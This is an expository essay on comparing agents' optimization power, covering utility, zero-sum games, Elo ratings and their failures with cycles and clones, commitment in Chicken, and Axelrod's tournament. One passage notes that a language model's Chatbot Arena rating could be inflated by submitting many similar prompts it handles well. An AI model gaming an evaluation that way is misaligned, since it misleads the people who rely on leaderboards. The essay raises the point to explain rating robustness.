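# Comparing optimization power between agents outside zero-sum games

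## What comparing two agents requires

Optimization power is how strongly an agent moves outcomes up its own preference ordering, compared with what would have happened otherwise. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the idea in two 2008 blog posts, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. He wanted to describe the strength of a mind, or of a mindless process such as natural selection, by what it brings about. One of his examples is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. An opponent can foresee that Deep Blue will win without being able to foresee its exact moves or the exact final position. On this view, the more powerful an agent is, the better an observer can predict outcomes from knowing what it wants.

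Comparing the power of two agents also seems easier in chess, because the players want opposite things and start from almost the same position, and one of them usually wins. These conditions rarely all hold outside games. Two shops on one street can both prosper or both fail, and two governments negotiating a treaty may care about different clauses. When, then, is "A steers outcomes more strongly than B" a definite claim, one whose truth doesn't depend on unstated conventions? Answering that requires some vocabulary from decision theory and game theory.

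### Preferences and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines an agent as an entity capable of deliberation and action, usually a person. Writers on optimization power also apply the word to computer programs and organizations. An outcome is one complete way the situation under study can turn out, and a preference ordering is the agent's ranking of outcomes from worst to best. Decision theorists normally assume that the ranking covers every pair of outcomes and has no cycles. The second assumption matters here because a process that cycles is not moving up a ranking. Yudkowsky gave the example of three gene variants, of which the first displaces the second, the second displaces the third, and the third displaces the first.

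A preference ordering doesn't specify how much better one outcome is than another, so averaging numbers that only record the order is meaningless. For example, a gamble with even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while one with even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Renumbering the best outcome from 5 to 10 preserves the order of the outcomes but raises the second gamble's average to 5, above the first's.

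Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found the missing information in people's choices between gambles. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, you prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. You are indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam gets the number 0 and Cardiff gets 1, Bangkok must get 1/4 · 0 + 3/4 · 1 = 3/4. Numbers whose expected values (averages weighted by probability) represent a person's choices between gambles form a utility function.

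The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok gets 4, and these numbers describe the same traveller equally well. Each is the old utility multiplied by 4, plus 1. In general, replacing every utility *u* with *a·u* + *b*, where *a* is positive, changes the expected utility *E* of every gamble to *a·E* + *b*. This keeps the gambles in the same order, so the agent makes the same choices. Wolfgang Schwarz, in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, compares this to temperature. Ten and twenty degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so "twice as hot" means nothing on either scale. Relative distances stay the same when the scale changes, so Bangkok is always three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

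Preferences alone don't let us compare utilities between people. Two travellers may share every preference in the example, including those over lotteries, and so make identical choices, even though the outcomes range from living hell to a dream come true for one and only from quite bad to bad for the other. This problem arises in Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence* (2008), which asks whether a system's intelligence could simply be the average utility it achieves. That average works for comparing one system with itself on different occasions, provided its utility function stays fixed, but not for comparing two systems with different utility functions, because anyone can add 3 to all of one system's utilities, or multiply them by 5, without changing what the system wants.

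### Games

Agents that affect one another are playing a game. The simplest kind is what Apt (2011), in *A Primer on Strategic Games*, calls a strategic game. Each player picks a strategy without seeing the others' picks, and the combination determines each player's payoff, in utility. *Computing Strong Game-Theoretic Strategies in Jotto* (2011) defines a zero-sum game as one in which the players' payoffs add up to zero whatever strategies they choose. In Matching Pennies, the standard small example, two players each show a coin, and the row player wins if the coins match. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

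| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A general-sum game puts no restriction on the payoffs, so players may gain or lose together. In the Prisoner's Dilemma each player either cooperates or defects:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff available against the other players' strategies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best response whatever the other player does, because it earns 3 rather than 2 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. The only Nash equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

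Matching Pennies has no equilibrium if each player must choose one side of the coin, because the losing player would rather switch. An equilibrium does exist if the players can randomize. When the column player shows heads with probability *q*, the row player's expected payoff is 2*q* − 1 from heads and 1 − 2*q* from tails, and these are equal only at *q* = 1/2. The same calculation applies to the other player, so at equilibrium each shows heads with probability 1/2 and has an expected payoff of 0.

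Because the units of utility are arbitrary, changing them can stop a game's payoffs from adding up to zero without changing how anyone plays. In Matching Pennies, doubling the column player's payoffs and adding 1 leaves that player's choices the same, but the cells become (1, −1) and (−1, 3), and the second pair no longer adds up to zero. The game is still one of pure conflict because some choice of units makes the payoffs cancel in every cell. No such units exist for the Prisoner's Dilemma, because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

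### Four choices behind any comparison

Comparing how strongly two agents steer outcomes requires a way to score success, a baseline for that score, a list of circumstances to hold fixed, and a rule for assigning credit for outcomes that several agents produce together. Changing any of these can change which agent ranks higher.

The most familiar requirement is a way to score results. Suppose one commuter takes 25 minutes to get to work nine days in ten and an hour on the tenth, while a neighbour on another route always takes 35 minutes. The first has the better average, 28.5 minutes, but the neighbour is never late for a meeting 40 minutes after leaving home. Which of them is better at getting to work depends on whether saving time or avoiding lateness matters more, and a preference for arriving sooner doesn't settle that.

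The baseline is the probability distribution over outcomes that would hold if the agent did nothing, or acted by default. A doctor whose patients all recover from their colds has a perfect record but has probably achieved very little, since they would have recovered anyway. A colleague who saves nine in ten pneumonia patients, when perhaps seven in ten would have lived untreated, has a worse record but has made more difference. Yudkowsky's baseline was what would happen "in the absence of optimization", but he noticed that people rarely use it when they judge intuitively. They give little credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee could hardly find it, because they implicitly measure from a human level of ability. The same solution is a considerable feat when measured from random noise. Two observers can therefore disagree about the same agent's power because they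 use different baselines.

An agent's circumstances are everything around it, including its tools, money, starting position and the other players. A commenter on *Optimization* observed that he might manage to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but that on a desert island his best effort would probably be a litter, or maybe a wooden bicycle. The other players are easy to forget. Someone who always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma earns 3 against a partner who cooperates and 1 against one who defects, so two players' earnings may differ only because they met different partners.

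Joint credit is the hardest of the four to settle by convention. Suppose two people carry a sofa upstairs that neither could lift alone. If each person's credit is whatever would have been lost without them, each gets credit for the whole sofa, and the total comes to two sofas. If they split the credit equally, a much weaker partner who contributed only just enough still gets half. In reply to the man with the junkyard, Yudkowsky pointed out that producing a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science as well as a crew of people, with a good deal of extra effort concentrated at the end. He said this was one reason he preferred to speak of "optimization processes" rather than single optimizers, but he offered no rule for dividing the credit.

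### Skill and resources

Wealth was the most immediate problem for the original definition. In a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, someone whom Yudkowsky addressed as Robin, evidently the economist Robin Hanson, objected that nothing yet distinguished the idea from "wealth and power, which also allow people to achieve apriori unlikely goals". A billionaire who wants a private island can buy one, and so achieves a goal that most people could not. Another reader answered that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, because someone who buys a phone acquires the work of the engineers who designed it. This reasonably explains where the buyer's power comes from, but the purchase doesn't make the buyer more intelligent.

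In a later comment, the village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now bring about far more of what he wants than Einstein can, but nobody would call him more intelligent. This case is harder than the billionaire's because a password is a piece of knowledge. The fool's advantage is that he can think of actions Einstein cannot, which is close to skill. One way to distinguish this advantage from skill is to ask what happens if Einstein learns the password too. The fool's lead disappears at once, whereas no equally simple gift would turn the fool into a physicist. Another commenter described the opposite case, a vastly intelligent AI on a machine with sensors and a power supply, which steers nothing because it cannot affect anything outside itself.

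Yudkowsky accepted that raw optimization power is not intelligence. In the summary of his next post, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, he proposed dividing optimization power by the resources needed, or by the amount of prior optimization that had gone into the system. If the divisor were instead the resources an agent *holds*, a person's measured intelligence would fall whenever they inherited money they had no use for.

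Dividing optimization by resources does not work well, and Yudkowsky soon conceded that it was naive. Suppose one mind achieves 40 units of optimization with a trillion computing operations and another achieves 80 with two trillion. The ratios are equal, but the minds need not be equally well designed, and he guessed that the second was probably better. He said he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one agent ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. This would leave some pairs unranked. If A does better with few resources and B does better with many, there may be no further fact about which is more skilful.

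Whether to count resources at all depends on what the comparison is for. Someone predicting which of two bidders will end up with a house should count their money, but someone choosing which of them to hire as her bidder should not, because the one she hires will bid with her money.

### Swapping seats

The standard way to control for position is to have the agents trade places, as teams do in duplicate bridge. In ordinary bridge, two partnerships play a deal once, and the side with the stronger cards has a large advantage. In a duplicate match, two teams play the same deal at two tables. Team A's players hold the North–South cards at one table and the East–West cards at the other, and Team B's players hold the remaining hands. If Team A scores +620 at the first table and −600 at the second, its net score for the deal is +20.

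The swap cancels the advantage of the cards. Let *v* be the advantage of holding the North–South cards and *d* the advantage of being Team A. Team A scores *v* + *d* at one table and −*v* + *d* at the other, for a total of 2*d*. In the example, *v* is 610 and *d* is 10, so a single table would have shown almost nothing but the luck of the deal. This assumes that the two advantages add. If Team A is good with strong cards and poor with weak ones, half the total is still its average edge over the two seats, but the total doesn't show the difference between them.

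Designers of contests between AI programs have adopted the method. Softmax, an AI company, has programs play each shuffled poker deck twice, moving the players half a table around for the second hand. Some luck remains. Henry Jones, who wrote on card games as "Cavendish", tried the idea in 1857 on whist, an ancestor of bridge. He concluded that it removed by far the greater part of the luck, though bad play still sometimes succeeded.

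The method also requires that agents who swap seats swap goals too. This happens in bridge, where everyone wants points for their own side. In Apt's Battle of the Sexes, two players get nothing unless they choose the same option. If both choose the first option, the row player gets 2 and the column player gets 1; the second option reverses these payoffs. Two programs can exchange roles in this game, payoffs included, but a married couple who disagree about how to spend the evening can't, because each would keep their own tastes after switching seats.

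Swapping seats also doesn't settle how to score the result. Suppose Team A wins three deals by 20 points each and loses a fourth by 450. Under board-a-match scoring, where every deal counts the same, Team A wins by three to one. Under International Match Points, a scale that compresses large differences, a margin of 20 is worth 1 point and a margin of 450 is worth 10, so Team A loses by 10 to 3. Bridge players adjust their play to the scoring, and will risk a contract for one extra trick under board-a-match but mostly won't under International Match Points.

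## Win rates and Elo in zero-sum games

A two-player zero-sum game settles most of the choices involved in comparing agents. Any change that one player prefers is worse for the other, so there is no joint gain to divide credit for. Players who swap seats also swap payoffs, which accounts for differences in position. The game also has a fixed baseline for measuring results, which John von Neumann proved to exist in 1928.

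### The value of a game

Kandasamy works through a small example in the lecture slides *Two Player Zero Sum Games*. The row player chooses A or B, the column player chooses C or D, and each cell of the payoff matrix gives the amount the column player pays the row player.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 2 |
| **B** | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the row player has to announce her choice first. If she announces A, the column player answers with C and she gets 0. If she announces B, he answers with D and she gets 1, so 1 is the most she can secure. If he has to announce first, he does best with D, because he loses at most 2 with D but could lose 5 with C. The row player therefore gets 1 if she goes first and 2 if he does.

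Randomizing closes this gap. If the row player chooses A with probability *x* and the column player chooses C with probability *y*, her expected payoff is 1 + *x* + 4*y* − 6*xy*. At *x* = 2/3 the terms containing *y* cancel, so she expects 5/3 whatever he does. He can hold her to the same 5/3 by choosing *y* = 1/6, which cancels the terms containing *x*. Either player could announce these probabilities in advance and lose nothing, as long as the actual draw stays secret.

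Von Neumann's minimax theorem extends this to every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. Write *u*(*x*, *y*) for the row player's expected payoff when the players use the randomized strategies *x* and *y*. Then

max over *x* of min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*) = min over *y* of max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *y*) = *v*.

The first expression is the most the row player can guarantee herself, and the second is the least the column player can hold her to. The two are equal, and this amount, *v*, is the value of the game. In the example, the game is worth 5/3 to the row player and −5/3 to the column player.

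A two-player zero-sum game may have several Nash equilibria, but each player gets the same payoff in all of them. Suppose (*x*, *y*) and (*x′*, *y′*) are both equilibria, and let *u* be the row player's payoff. Because *x* is a best response to *y*, *u*(*x*, *y*) is at least *u*(*x′*, *y*). Because *y′* is the column player's best response to *x′*, and he wants *u* to be low, *u*(*x′*, *y*) is at least *u*(*x′*, *y′*). So *u*(*x*, *y*) is at least *u*(*x′*, *y′*). Swapping the two equilibria in this argument gives the reverse inequality, so the two payoffs are equal. A University of Edinburgh (2026) lecture proves that this common payoff is the value of the game. The pair (*x*, *y′*) is also an equilibrium, so neither player has to guess which equilibrium the other has in mind.

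Both properties can fail when a third player joins, even if the payoffs still add up to zero. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* (Cai, Candogan and colleagues) gives an example with three players in a row, each playing Matching Pennies with their neighbours. Ann can only show heads. Bob wins a point from Ann if his coin differs from hers, and a point from Carol if his coin matches hers; otherwise he loses the point. If Carol shows heads, Bob wins one point and loses one whatever he does. If he then shows tails, Ann loses a point and Carol gains one. If he tosses his coin instead, Ann and Carol both expect 0. Both are equilibria, so whether Carol finishes ahead of Ann depends on a choice that makes no difference to Bob's payoff.

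### Strictly competitive games

These results can apply even when the payoffs don't add up to zero. For example, the earlier version of Matching Pennies with one player's payoffs doubled and raised by 1 is still a game of pure conflict. Game theorists call a two-player game strictly competitive if any change in the players' randomized strategies either leaves both expected payoffs the same or raises one and lowers the other.

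Any strictly competitive game can be turned into a zero-sum game by rescaling and shifting one player's payoffs. Robert Aumann asserted this in 1987, and Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, trace the observation to a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. In 2009 Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, reported that they could find no proof and supplied two. Let *a* be the row player's payoff in a cell and *b* the column player's loss. They proved that in a strictly competitive game *b* = λ*a* + μ, with the same constants λ > 0 and μ in every cell. These changes of unit and zero point are exactly the ones that preserve a utility function's meaning.

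One of the proofs starts by rescaling the row player's payoffs and the column player's losses so that each set runs from 0 to 1. The row player's best cells must be the column player's worst, and her worst must be his best, so her payoff and his loss agree in any cell where either is 0 or 1. Suppose, for example, that the largest disagreement is in a cell where her payoff is 0.4 and his loss is 0.6. The players can also give her an expected payoff of exactly 0.4 by randomizing between strategies that lead to a 1 and strategies that lead to a 0. Strict competition then requires his expected loss to be 0.6, so the average disagreement across the mixture must be 0.2. But the mixture puts some weight on a cell where the numbers agree, and no cell has a disagreement larger than 0.2, so the average must be less than 0.2. This contradiction shows that the numbers agree in every cell.

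The definition has to cover gambles as well as definite outcomes. Most football leagues award three points for a win, one for a draw and none for a loss, so two opposing teams rank the three results in opposite orders. But if the teams are evenly matched, each expects 1.5 points from a match that is sure to produce a winner and only 1 from a draw, so both would prefer to avoid a draw if they care about expected points. Under the older rule of two points for a win, the total was always two, so the teams had no such common interest.

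Adler and colleagues covered games with finitely many strategies, and Khan and colleagues extended the result to infinite ones. Together, the theorems show that in any two-player game that isn't zero-sum up to rescaling, some change of strategies helps both players, or helps one without hurting the other. The forum post *zero sum is a misnomer* illustrates the difference by plotting each outcome with one player's payoff on each axis. In a game of pure conflict, the points all lie on one downward-sloping line.

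### Safe play and exploitation

We can use the value of a game to grade a strategy without choosing a particular opponent, so the ranking of strategies doesn't change when new opponents arrive. A strategy's exploitability is the value of the game minus the expected payoff it earns against the opponent's best response. In Kandasamy's game, the row player's equilibrium mix has an exploitability of 0. Always choosing B guarantees only 1, so its exploitability is 2/3, and always choosing A guarantees 0, so its exploitability is 5/3.

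A player who can't be exploited may still do worse than others against the opponents they actually face. The equilibrium mix earns 5/3 whatever the column player does. If the column player always chooses C, a row player who always chooses B earns 5, but that falls to 1 if the column player notices and switches to D. In his lecture slides, Nisarg Shah asks students whether they would always play the safe strategy in a real zero-sum game. A player with good evidence that the opponent is weak has a reason to depart from it, but doing so usually makes that player exploitable.

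An unexploitable player can still do badly in a tournament. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses among the three options at random with equal probability breaks even on average against everyone, including people who always play rock. If the field is full of people who always play rock, someone who always plays paper will win the tournament and the unexploitable player will finish well behind. In larger games, unexploitable players do profit from some mistakes, because many blunders lose to any competent reply, but they don't try to provoke those mistakes.

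Strength in a zero-sum game can refer to a worst-case guarantee or to average results against a given population, and an agent may be much stronger by one measure than by the other. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel et al., 2020) notes that human players found exploits against OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the team game Dota 2. It also notes that DeepMind trained its StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, partly against "exploiter" agents meant to find such weaknesses.

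Measuring a worst case exactly is hard because it requires knowing the best response. A computer can find the value and an equilibrium by linear programming, in time that grows moderately with the number of strategies. But a strategy in this sense is a complete plan for every position, and Czarnecki and colleagues put the number of strategies in tic-tac-toe above 10^567. Tic-tac-toe is still easy to solve by working backwards from finished games, but nobody can do this for full-sized Go. Evaluators therefore usually measure results against whatever opponents they have instead.

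### Elo ratings

The simplest summary of such results is the average win rate, with a draw counted as half a win. A player can raise this average by entering weaker tournaments. Giving everyone the same schedule prevents that, but the average still depends on which opponents are chosen. Marris, Lanctot and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria*, point out that a plain average treats every opponent in the pool as equally likely, although in practice opponents favour their strongest strategies.

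Arpad Elo devised a system for chess that corrects for the strength of the opposition. Each player has a rating *R*, and the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score when the players meet:

expected score of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)).

If A leads by 200 points, the exponent is −0.5, 10^−0.5 is about 0.32, and A's expected score is 1/1.32, or 0.76. With a 400-point lead, A's expected score is 0.91. Only rating differences matter, so adding 1,000 to everyone's rating changes no prediction. The system can also predict results between players who have never met, which a table of win rates can't do.

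After each game the players' ratings move toward the result:

new *R*_A = old *R*_A + *K* × (actual score − expected score).

Elo used 16 or 32 for *K*. With *K* at 32, a favourite who leads by 200 points gains 7.7 points by winning and loses 24.3 by losing, and the opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. If the favourite scores the predicted 0.76, these changes cancel on average and both ratings stay about the same. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) proved more generally, in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, that if every pair in a pool has played many games and all pairs count equally, the ratings settle when each player's total predicted score equals their total actual score. Very different sets of results can have the same totals and therefore produce the same ratings.

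The formula relies on the assumption that a single number can describe each player's strength. A lead of 200 points corresponds to odds of about 3.16 to 1, and when leads add, odds multiply. So if A leads B by 200 and B leads C by 200, A must lead C by 400, with odds of 10 to 1. Balduzzi and colleagues state that Elo ratings can reproduce a full table of results if and only if, for every three players, the odds of A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A multiply to 1.

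This requires more than that the players can be ranked. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, describe a pool of three players that Elo ranks incorrectly even though their order is clear. The first player narrowly beats both of the others, and the second beats the third by a wide margin. Suppose the narrow win rates are 55%, the wide one is 95%, and every pair meets equally often. The second player then wins 70% of its games overall, and the first wins 55%. Fitted Elo ratings put the second player about 77 points ahead of the first, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 61% in their games, although the first player actually wins 55% of them.

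Whether this is a mistake depends on what the rating is for. Someone betting on a match between the top two should back the first player. A sponsor who wants the most points from a league containing all three should prefer the second, who scores more against the weakest player. Elo is meant to predict individual matches, and by that standard it fails here.

### Cycles and clones

Sometimes agents have no correct order from best to worst. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. Each agent averages a 50% win rate against the other two, so Elo gives all three the same rating and predicts 50% for every match. Equal ratings are defensible as a ranking, since none of the three is best, but the predictions are wrong by 40 percentage points in every match. Under Elo, the odds multiplied around any cycle must equal 1, but here they come to 9 × 9 × 9 = 729.

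If a clone of B enters the pool, it gets the same results as B against A and C, and wins half its games against B.

| | vs A | vs B | vs clone of B | vs C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 |
| **B** | 0.1 | – | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| **Clone of B** | 0.1 | 0.5 | – | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| **C** | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | – | 0.37 |

A is now in first place and C is last, although nobody plays any differently, because A has a second opponent that it beats and C has a second one that it loses to. Elo ratings follow the average win rates. If all pairs play equally often, A's rating settles about 72 points above B's and C's about 72 points below, so the predicted score for A against C is 0.70, even though C wins 90% of those games. With ten copies of B in the pool, A's average rises to 0.83 and C's falls to 0.17. If the extra entrants had been copies of C, B would have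 come first, so whoever chooses the entrants can determine which agent ranks first.

Near-copies of an agent can also distort Elo. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) defines clones as agents that perform similarly, and reports that Elo's prediction error can rise very quickly as clones are added. AI developers often produce near-copies by saving a program at successive stages of training or by changing a few settings. Balduzzi and colleagues were concerned about training methods that keep a population of agents and use Elo to decide which to develop further, because an agent's rating rises whenever the population fills up with copies of an agent it beats.

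Redundant test questions can have the same effect. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users submit prompts and compare language models' answers. Anyone could raise a model's score by submitting many similar prompts that the model handles well. Replacements such as Nash averaging are attractive mainly because they are clone-invariant, meaning that adding copies leaves ratings unchanged. Nash averaging rates agents against an equilibrium mixture of the pool.

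### How often cycles occur

An earlier paper by Karl Tuyls and others had reported a cycle among Go programs that included versions of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the game in the mid-2010s. To see how Elo ratings work when there is a cycle, Balduzzi and colleagues fitted them to the results of seven versions of AlphaGo and one rival program, Zen. Zen formed a cycle with two of the AlphaGo versions, one using AlphaGo's value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other using its policy network, which proposes moves.

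| Match | Actual score of first-named | Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **Value-network version vs policy-network version** | 0.7 | 0.41 |
| **Policy-network version vs Zen** | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| **Zen vs value-network version** | 0.6 | 0.42 |

Elo predicted the wrong winner in two of the three matches. When the researchers gave each program two extra numbers to represent cyclic relationships, all three predictions were correct. This shows that cycles occur between serious programs, but one cycle among eight programs is weak evidence of how common they are.

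Czarnecki and colleagues proposed that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents overall strength and width represents the number of different styles that counter one another at that strength. There are few ways to play very well or, for players trying to lose, as badly as possible, so most cycles should occur at intermediate strength.

Their support includes a proof that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. The construction is artificial. Each player first uses half the board to encode which strategy they are following, through the order in which they place stones. The players then look up who is supposed to win that pairing and play to produce that result. Because the list of winners can be anything, it can form one enormous cycle. The researchers acknowledged that such strategies are very weak and that people are unlikely to use them, so the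 proof shows how long cycles can be but not how often players run into them.

For evidence closer to real play, "Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" reports experiments on nine games, with about 1,000 agents for most games. The researchers varied how far ahead search programs looked, ran each setting with different random seeds, and included some programs that tried to lose. They then found an equilibrium mixture over all the agents in a game, removed the agents in that mixture as the top layer, and repeated the process on the rest. In a layer with many agents, avoiding exploitation requires a mix of many styles. The layers were largest at middling strength and shrank toward both ends, though on a tiny 3×3 Go board the strongest layer still contained more than one agent. The sampling method may favour a tidy result, because search depth is itself a single scale of strength.

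Records of human games also have the spinning-top shape. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found it by counting three-way cycles in chess results. *JiangJun* (2023) examined more than 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and found the most cycles among players whose average win rate was between 0.4 and 0.6.

Bertrand and colleagues used much larger collections, with 4.7 million chess games between more than 40,000 players on the website Lichess and 1.7 million StarCraft games between 20,000 tournament players. They gave each player one number for strength and another for consistency, meaning how reliably the player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. When they kept only pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, the fitted model contained no cycles. StarCraft also looked mostly transitive, but less so than chess, even among pairs with more than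 200 games. The chess result is only limited reassurance, because the data came only from strong players, with at least one rated 2400 or more in each game. These players are close to the top of the spinning top, where Czarnecki and colleagues would expect few cycles anyway.

More recent work suggests that Elo often ranks agents well despite its faults. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) tests how quickly different methods recover a ranking of agents from noisy scores on many tasks. In each round, a method received two agents' scores on one task, and the Elo versions treated the higher score as a win. The paper calls Elo "a consistently reliable choice". On data from eight agents playing 57 Atari video games, Elo's average error in identifying and ordering the top three agents was 0.033 after 10,000 rounds, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst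 possible). A newer method based on voting theory had an error of 0.019, while Nash averaging and a plain average of scores both had errors of about 0.24.

Those errors measure distance from a single reference ranking. For the artificial data, the researchers generated each task's ranking as a noisy version of one true order. For the Atari games, they used the order that disagreed least with the 57 separate rankings. Elo's good record therefore applies to cases where one order fits the data reasonably well. When A, B and C form a cycle, no such order exists, and more games between them only confirm the cycle.

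## Why beating an opponent and doing well come apart in other games

Ranking agents by their results relies on the usually unstated assumption that a stronger agent can do anything a weaker one can, and so should do at least as well in the same role. By this reasoning, if A does better than B in the same role, B can't be the stronger agent.

In a two-player zero-sum game, it is reasonable to treat beating an opponent as doing well. Extra strategies and information can't lower the amount a player can guarantee, because the player is free to ignore them. For example, a player of Matching Pennies who sees the other coin before choosing wins every round instead of half of them, even if the opponent knows this. In other games, extra options and information can both leave a player worse off, and a player who outscores nearly every opponent can still finish near the bottom in total points.

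### The driver who can't steer

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each either swerves or keeps going.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Straight** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

Going straight is the best response to a driver who swerves, and swerving is the best response to one who goes straight. Suppose the row driver's steering wheel has come off, and the column driver, a perfect reasoner, can see this. The column driver gets 2 if he swerves and 0 if he goes straight, so he swerves, and the row driver gets 4. Trading places cancels the luck of the cards in duplicate bridge, but it doesn't remove the advantage here, because the driver without a wheel still gets 4.

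She would probably have done worse with a working car. If nothing distinguishes the two drivers, the natural equilibrium is the one in which they behave alike. When the other driver swerves with probability *q*, swerving earns 2 + *q* on average and going straight earns 4*q*. These are equal at *q* = 2/3, so each driver earns about 2.67 on average, and they crash one time in nine.

The argument fails because copying a weaker agent's moves doesn't make others believe the same things about the stronger agent. A driver with a working wheel can also go straight, but the column driver swerves because he knows that a driver without one can't turn.

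The economist Thomas Schelling analysed many such cases in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". An army that burns the bridge behind it has fewer options than before, but the enemy can no longer frighten it into retreating. Myerson (2009) notes in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that von Neumann had reduced games that unfold over time to a single stage at which everyone chooses at once. A payoff table like the one for Chicken describes such a stage. Commitments happen before it, so an analyst who wants to include them has to add the earlier moves or draw a new table.

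More information can hurt a player for the same reason. Suppose both cars work, but the row driver chooses first and the column driver sees her choice. She goes straight, knowing that he will swerve, and he gets 2. If he couldn't see her choice and she knew it, the game would have three equilibria, worth 4, 2.67 and 2 to him, so seeing her choice leaves him with the lowest of the three payoffs. Seeing it wouldn't hurt him if she didn't know that he could. She might then swerve two times in three, as in the equilibrium where both drivers use the same strategy, and he would average 3.33 by responding optimally to each choice.

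### When both players can commit

A natural reply is that the supposedly perfect reasoner played imperfectly, because someone who understood Chicken would have removed his own steering wheel before the other driver lost hers. On this view, making commitments is a strategic skill, and the comparison started too late to measure it.

This answer is good when the commitment was deliberate. But a driver whose wheel fell off because of a rusty bolt also gets 4, so we can't tell planning from luck by a single result. Restarting the contest many times from an earlier point would help, since a planner would remove the wheel every time and a rusty bolt would fail only occasionally.

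If both drivers can commit, they face the same problem one stage earlier, when each must decide whether to pull off the wheel. If both do, they crash and get 0. If only one does, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 2. If neither does, suppose that both swerve and get 3. These are the payoffs of Chicken again, with "pull off the wheel" in place of "go straight". The driver who commits first and is seen doing it has the advantage, but may not be better at anything else.

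Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* defines an agent's power as how well it could do, averaged over many possible goals, if everyone else's strategies stayed fixed. This definition leaves out the power to change others' strategies through commitment. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, acknowledged the omission in a comment, giving the example of a player who gets the other to swerve in Chicken by being certain to tear off the steering wheel.

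The drivers could also make conditional commitments. If the row driver binds herself to do whatever the column driver does, his best response is to swerve, and both get 3. But if he has already bound himself to go straight, her rule makes them crash. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a tournament in which entrants submit written strategies that can refer to each other. In each round one entrant is the dictator, who can share or take, and a language model reads both entrants' strategies and applies the dictator's. An entrant can therefore write a rule such as sharing only with those whose rules would share. How much the entrant earns from that rule depends on how many others wrote compatible ones.

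### Winning a tournament without winning a match

In Chicken, ability can lower a player's payoff. A player in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can outscore its opponents and still earn little.

*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) describes a tournament for which the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs that would play the game repeatedly against each other. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. In each round, the players got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got nothing. The program with the most total points won.

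The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. It can never outscore its partner in a match. If the partner defects while tit for tat cooperates, the partner takes a five-point lead. Tit for tat then defects until the partner cooperates again, and wins back the five points in that round. So every match ends with tit for tat level or five points behind.

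*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full table of scores and counts who outscored whom. Tit for tat had the highest average of any program, 504 points a match, but won none of its matches. Another entry, Joss, played like tit for tat but occasionally defected without provocation. By the scores in the table, Joss outscored 12 of its 14 opponents and tied with the other two, yet it averaged 304 points and came 12th. (The paper's text attributes the 12 wins to a different entry, Feld, but by the match scores Feld won only 10.) Joss beat tit for tat by 230 to 225, but each would have scored 600 if both had cooperated throughout.

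Across the whole tournament, a program's rank by points had almost no correlation with its rank by wins (−0.10). In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs and occasional random errors, Rapoport and colleagues found a correlation of −0.45, so programs that won more matches tended to earn fewer points.

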